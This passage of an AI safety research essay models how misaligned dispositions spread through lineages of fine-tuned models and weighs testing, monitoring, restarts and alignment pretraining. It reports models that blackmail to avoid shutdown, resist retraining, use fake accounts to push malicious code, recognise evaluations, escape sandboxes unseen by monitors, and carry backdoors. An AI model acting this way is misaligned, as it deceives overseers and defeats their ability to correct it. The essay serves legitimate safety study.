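The two-state chain shows how much replacement could matter. Suppose that after each round of modification, new models replace a fraction d of the population, and that a share n of these are misaligned. The misaligned share then settles at

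[(1 − d)a + dn] / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − a − b)].

With the earlier values of a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the limit falls from 83 to about 10 per cent if aligned newcomers replace 30 per cent of models in each round. If a fifth of the newcomers are misaligned, the limit is 28 per cent.

New models could still acquire a disposition by training on older models' outputs, and outsiders have little chance of tracing this. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 but only about 39 per cent in 2025.

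### Missing records

Gaps in the records of parentage can be partly repaired. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check a claimed parent using the models' weights. The method subtracts the child's weights from the parent's and adds the difference to the weights the parent's own training started from, producing a third model. If the claim is true, the responses of the child and this third model should together account for the parent's. The method can expose false claims of descent, but it requires the parent's starting weights, which an outsider may not have.

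Some information about derivative models is hard to recover. After 10a Labs collected its data, Triangle104's account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. A later survey would miss them, and if unsafe models disappear more often than others, the surviving population would look safer than the one people had used. Public records also omit models that companies fine-tune privately. The American radio station WYSU (2026) points out that developers cannot monitor how people use open models, because these run on users' own computers.

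The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has published repeated tests of the same dispositions in random samples of derivatives. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the share of models with a disposition, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to test about 2,300 models at each date. Han and Takahashi tested 24, including some larger models. Even a sample of thousands could miss a backdoor, because the testers would have to find its trigger first.

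## What could stop misaligned dispositions from accumulating?

Developers can withdraw misaligned models, start again from a clean ancestor, or give a model aligned behaviour that later training does not easily remove. Some evidence supports each approach, but all three work less well when the misalignment is hidden.

### Finding and withdrawing misaligned models

Suppose that developers test every model after each round of modification, before anyone builds on it, and that they find and withdraw a misaligned model with probability d. In the two-state chain, the misaligned share before testing is

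p = m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a,

and the share among the models that remain is

(1 − d)p / (1 − dp).

With the earlier values of a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, the long-run result depends heavily on d.

| Misaligned models withdrawn in each round (%) | Misaligned share in the long run (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83 |
| 2 | 77 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 10 | 41 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 |

The case in which misaligned models never recover (b = 0) shows why weak testing achieves so little. In each round, modification makes a fraction a of aligned models misaligned, and testing then removes a fraction d of the misaligned ones. If d is smaller than a, the aligned group shrinks faster and eventually disappears. Testing prevents this only if d is larger than a, in which case the misaligned share settles at a(1 − d)/[d(1 − a)], or about 21 per cent when d is 0.2.

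d is the product of the chances that somebody tests the model, that the test detects the problem and that the model then disappears from use. If developers tested one derivative in ten with a test that caught half of the misaligned ones, d would be at most 0.05. False alarms also reduce the benefit of testing. If testing led developers to withdraw 20 per cent of misaligned models but also 5 per cent of aligned ones, the long-run misaligned share would be about 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without false alarms.

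A company can reach a high d for its own models because it can test every version and choose which to develop further. On a public site, nobody has to test models, and other accounts may copy a model before its developer withdraws it.

### Why testing can favour hidden misalignment

Now suppose one in ten newly misaligned models misbehaves only in situations that the test doesn't cover. The test removes half of the visibly misaligned models each round and none of the hidden ones. Both kinds recover with probability 0.01, and every model starts aligned.

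| Share of models (%) | Ten rounds, no testing | Ten rounds, testing | Long run, no testing | Long run, testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 62 | 90 | 17 | 20 |
| Visibly misaligned | 35 | 4 | 75 | 1 |
| Misaligned but hidden | 4 | 6 | 8 | 80 |

Over ten rounds, the test cuts total misalignment from 38 to 10 per cent, so it is clearly worth having. In the long run it achieves almost nothing, because hidden misalignment replaces the visible kind. Few real lineages last long enough for this to happen, but after ten rounds the hidden share is already somewhat higher than it would have been without the test.

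Testing also causes damaged models to leave fewer descendants, a condition for survival of the flattest that public model families otherwise lack. In the earlier example of a rare but durable backdoor, the share of backdoored models would more than triple in five rounds if a test could not detect the backdoor but led to the withdrawal of every model that had lost its original disposition.

Some real misaligned models would usually pass a standard test. Suppose that a tester collects 100 answers to the usual questions used to test for emergent misalignment and withdraws any model that gives at least two misaligned answers. The test would almost certainly catch a GPT-4o model trained only on insecure code. But it would have at most a 6 per cent chance of catching each of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mixture of insecure code and good chat answers. Those models misbehaved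 mainly when asked to format their answers as code.

The effect of screening on a whole population is still an inference, because nobody has screened a family of models over several generations and counted the misaligned dispositions that remained. The nearest evidence comes from training models against a test, not from withdrawing those that fail it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios lowered the measured rate of such behaviour but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But the test had become a poor guide to the model's general behaviour, because in situations far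 from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

A model that recognises a test creates a similar problem. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that a model capable of deceiving and of recognising tests may appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research methods, gives the real example of a misleading result from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0 per cent on Anthropic's misalignment tests but had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 per cent of test runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

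A well-behaved model might recognise every test and act the same way regardless, so what matters is how much the recognition changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness shaping a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36 per cent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

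During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but acknowledges that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

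### Watching models in use

Developers can also monitor models after release, when the models meet situations that no test anticipated. Often another model reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. This could catch misalignment that depends on context, but it seems to be getting less effective. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

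In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so it measures ability rather than inclination. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

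Inspecting a model's internal activity may reveal what its answers and written reasoning don't. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on such methods, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Few developers who fine-tune open models would have the skills or time for this, but they could use a detector that someone else built for the base model, if it still worked after fine-tuning.

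### Restarting from a clean ancestor

If developers suspect a model is misaligned, they can return to an ancestor that seems trustworthy and repeat the later training. The new model inherits none of the weight changes made since that ancestor. In the two-state chain, if all the ancestors are aligned and developers restart after every three rounds, the misaligned share never rises above 14 per cent, even without testing. Restarting also works on hidden misalignment, because developers do not have to detect a disposition to discard it.

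A restarted model can still inherit misaligned dispositions if developers train it on examples that the suspect model wrote. Subliminal learning makes this worse when developers restart from the same base, because hidden traits spread best between models that share one. Switching to an unrelated base would block most of this hidden transfer, but the new model could still learn from examples that openly show the bad behaviour.

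How much this matters depends on how often the disposition passes through the data. Suppose each restarted model trains on its predecessor's outputs, and a misaligned predecessor makes it misaligned 30 per cent of the time. With restarts every three rounds, the misaligned share just before each restart would settle at about 19 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if the disposition were never passed on. If it were always passed on, the share would climb to 83 per cent, the same as with no restarts.

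Companies already choose with some care which models write their training data. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write examples of good behaviour because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misalignment they were trying to remove. The writing model can still introduce something nobody asked for. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) gives a self-described anecdote in which Claude Opus 5.5 was helping to write documents that would teach another model to accept correction, and added a clause allowing a model to refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. In tests, the trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it had seen, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. Lundqvist could find this clause by reading the instructions, but reading would not reveal a trait hidden in number sequences.

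How much a developer loses by restarting depends on how far back they have to go. A developer who has kept the original model and all the data can run the fine-tuning again. Someone who built on other people's derivatives usually can't, because the others may not have published their data. Most of the model descriptions that Han and Takahashi examined did not even name a dataset. Restarting would then mean losing the improvements that made the derivative worth choosing.

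If the base model is suspect, someone has to train a new one. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000. These models perform about as well as Llama 2, released in 2023, and a current leading model would cost vastly more. A new base model may also pick up misaligned dispositions from its training text if that text includes backdoored documents or the outputs of older models.

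### Aligned behaviour from pretraining

The worry depends on aligned behaviour being fragile. Safety training usually comes last and uses little data compared with pretraining, so Tice and colleagues tried putting alignment into pretraining. They trained models on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word), which included ordinary discussion of AI. For one version, they filtered out most of this discussion. For two others, they added documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted either well or badly.

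The team then gave each model questions that described similar situations and had it choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written the extra documents to match 2,671 questions drawn from articles about AI safety. Another 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions (%) | Misaligned choices, textbook questions (%) |
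|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31 | 22 |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Much of the benefit lasted after all the models went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. When a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the aligned documents made misaligned choices on 9 per cent of the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The team then fine-tuned the models on another 1.86 million conversations, made up of programming tasks and multiple-choice questions. Misalignment stayed at about the same level in each model, with no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues had described.

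This is a much longer test than the other experiments, in which 100 or 5,000 harmless examples removed refusals. But it measured which of two options a model chooses, not whether the model refuses harmful requests or how it acts as an agent. The alignment also didn't protect against bad data. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, every model became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mixture did consistently better than the others.

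Developers don't have to train a new model from scratch to use the method. Tice and colleagues took the ordinary model and continued its pretraining for one billion tokens, half of them from the aligned documents. After SFT and preference training, it made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model trained on such documents throughout. They estimate that a billion tokens of synthetic documents cost about $500 to generate. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

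The result held only partly when it was tested on a stronger model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes training a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 of the same documents. One copy was trained on documents about aligned AI, one on documents about misaligned AI, and one skipped this stage. All three then had SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on misaligned AI behaved about as well as the copy trained on aligned AI, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

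OpenAI tried only one set of documents, inserted at one stage, so other versions of the method may work better. Still, the result suggests that much of what lasted in the smaller models was a habit of answering a certain kind of question.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training data whose effects would generalise further. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. The average rate was 22 per cent before extra training. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation reduced it only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the training answers also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

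A different dataset achieved the same with 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many. In its examples, the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing one itself. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment, which makes it less likely that it had merely learned to pass a particular test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

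The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that such documents can change what a model learns from later training. Two models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values even after identical alignment training.

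To test whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues put four versions of a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning. The versions trained on the constitution kept their advantage to the end. But this reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. People who train a derivative model further usually have other aims, such as better programming or a particular tone of voice. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement would survive that kind of training.

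Reinforcement learning can also instil good dispositions directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) rewarded an open model with 20 billion parameters for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on subjects outside its training and became better at resisting prompts that told it to play a bad character. The effect was much weaker in other models. The most important threat to a lineage involves changes to the weights, which are harder to resist than prompts.

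Lindsey is less optimistic about alignment training in general, writing that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice dataset, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that most obvious approaches generalised badly. Durability alone is therefore not enough. A model could keep behaving well in conversation through ten rounds of fine-tuning and still act badly as an agent, because its good behaviour never generalised to agentic tasks.

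### Robustness helps good dispositions too

Survival of the flattest favours whichever dispositions best survive modification, aligned or misaligned, so it would favour aligned behaviour if developers could make that more durable than misaligned behaviour. After five rounds at the retention rates in the opening example, there would be 7.6 saboteurs for every model that refuses. If developers raised the retention rate of refusals from 0.6 to 0.95, that ratio would fall to about 0.76.

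Testing can strengthen this effect. Suppose that half of a group of aligned models each have a 0.95 probability of staying aligned per round, the other half have a 0.6 probability, and developers withdraw every model that loses its alignment. After three rounds, the more durable models would make up about 80 per cent of the survivors, even though nobody deliberately selected for durability. This requires a test that distinguishes real alignment from apparent alignment. Otherwise, models with durable hidden misalignment also become a larger share of the survivors.

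Durability and testing also work well together in the two-state chain. If more durable alignment reduced a from 0.05 to 0.005, the long-run misaligned share would fall from 83 to 33 per cent. Using tests to withdraw 20 per cent of misaligned models in each round would, alone, reduce the share from 83 to 20 per cent. Doing both would reduce it to about 2 per cent.

The methods that make good behaviour last can do the same for bad behaviour. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, SFT and preference training removed the effect of misaligned documents spread throughout pretraining, and the model ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model. But when the team added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained. Such late additions could be made deliberately by an attacker who publishes a base model, or accidentally by a careless developer.

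Durable alignment would also preserve its designers' mistakes. If a company gives a model a value that later turns out to be wrong, every developer who builds on the model will find that value harder to correct. A model might protect such a value by recognising that it is in training and pretending to have the values its trainers want. Tice and colleagues suggest that this is less likely if the model already has roughly the right values when post-training begins, but they have not tested this. Willingness to accept correction may therefore be the most useful disposition to make durable, because later developers could then correct the others.
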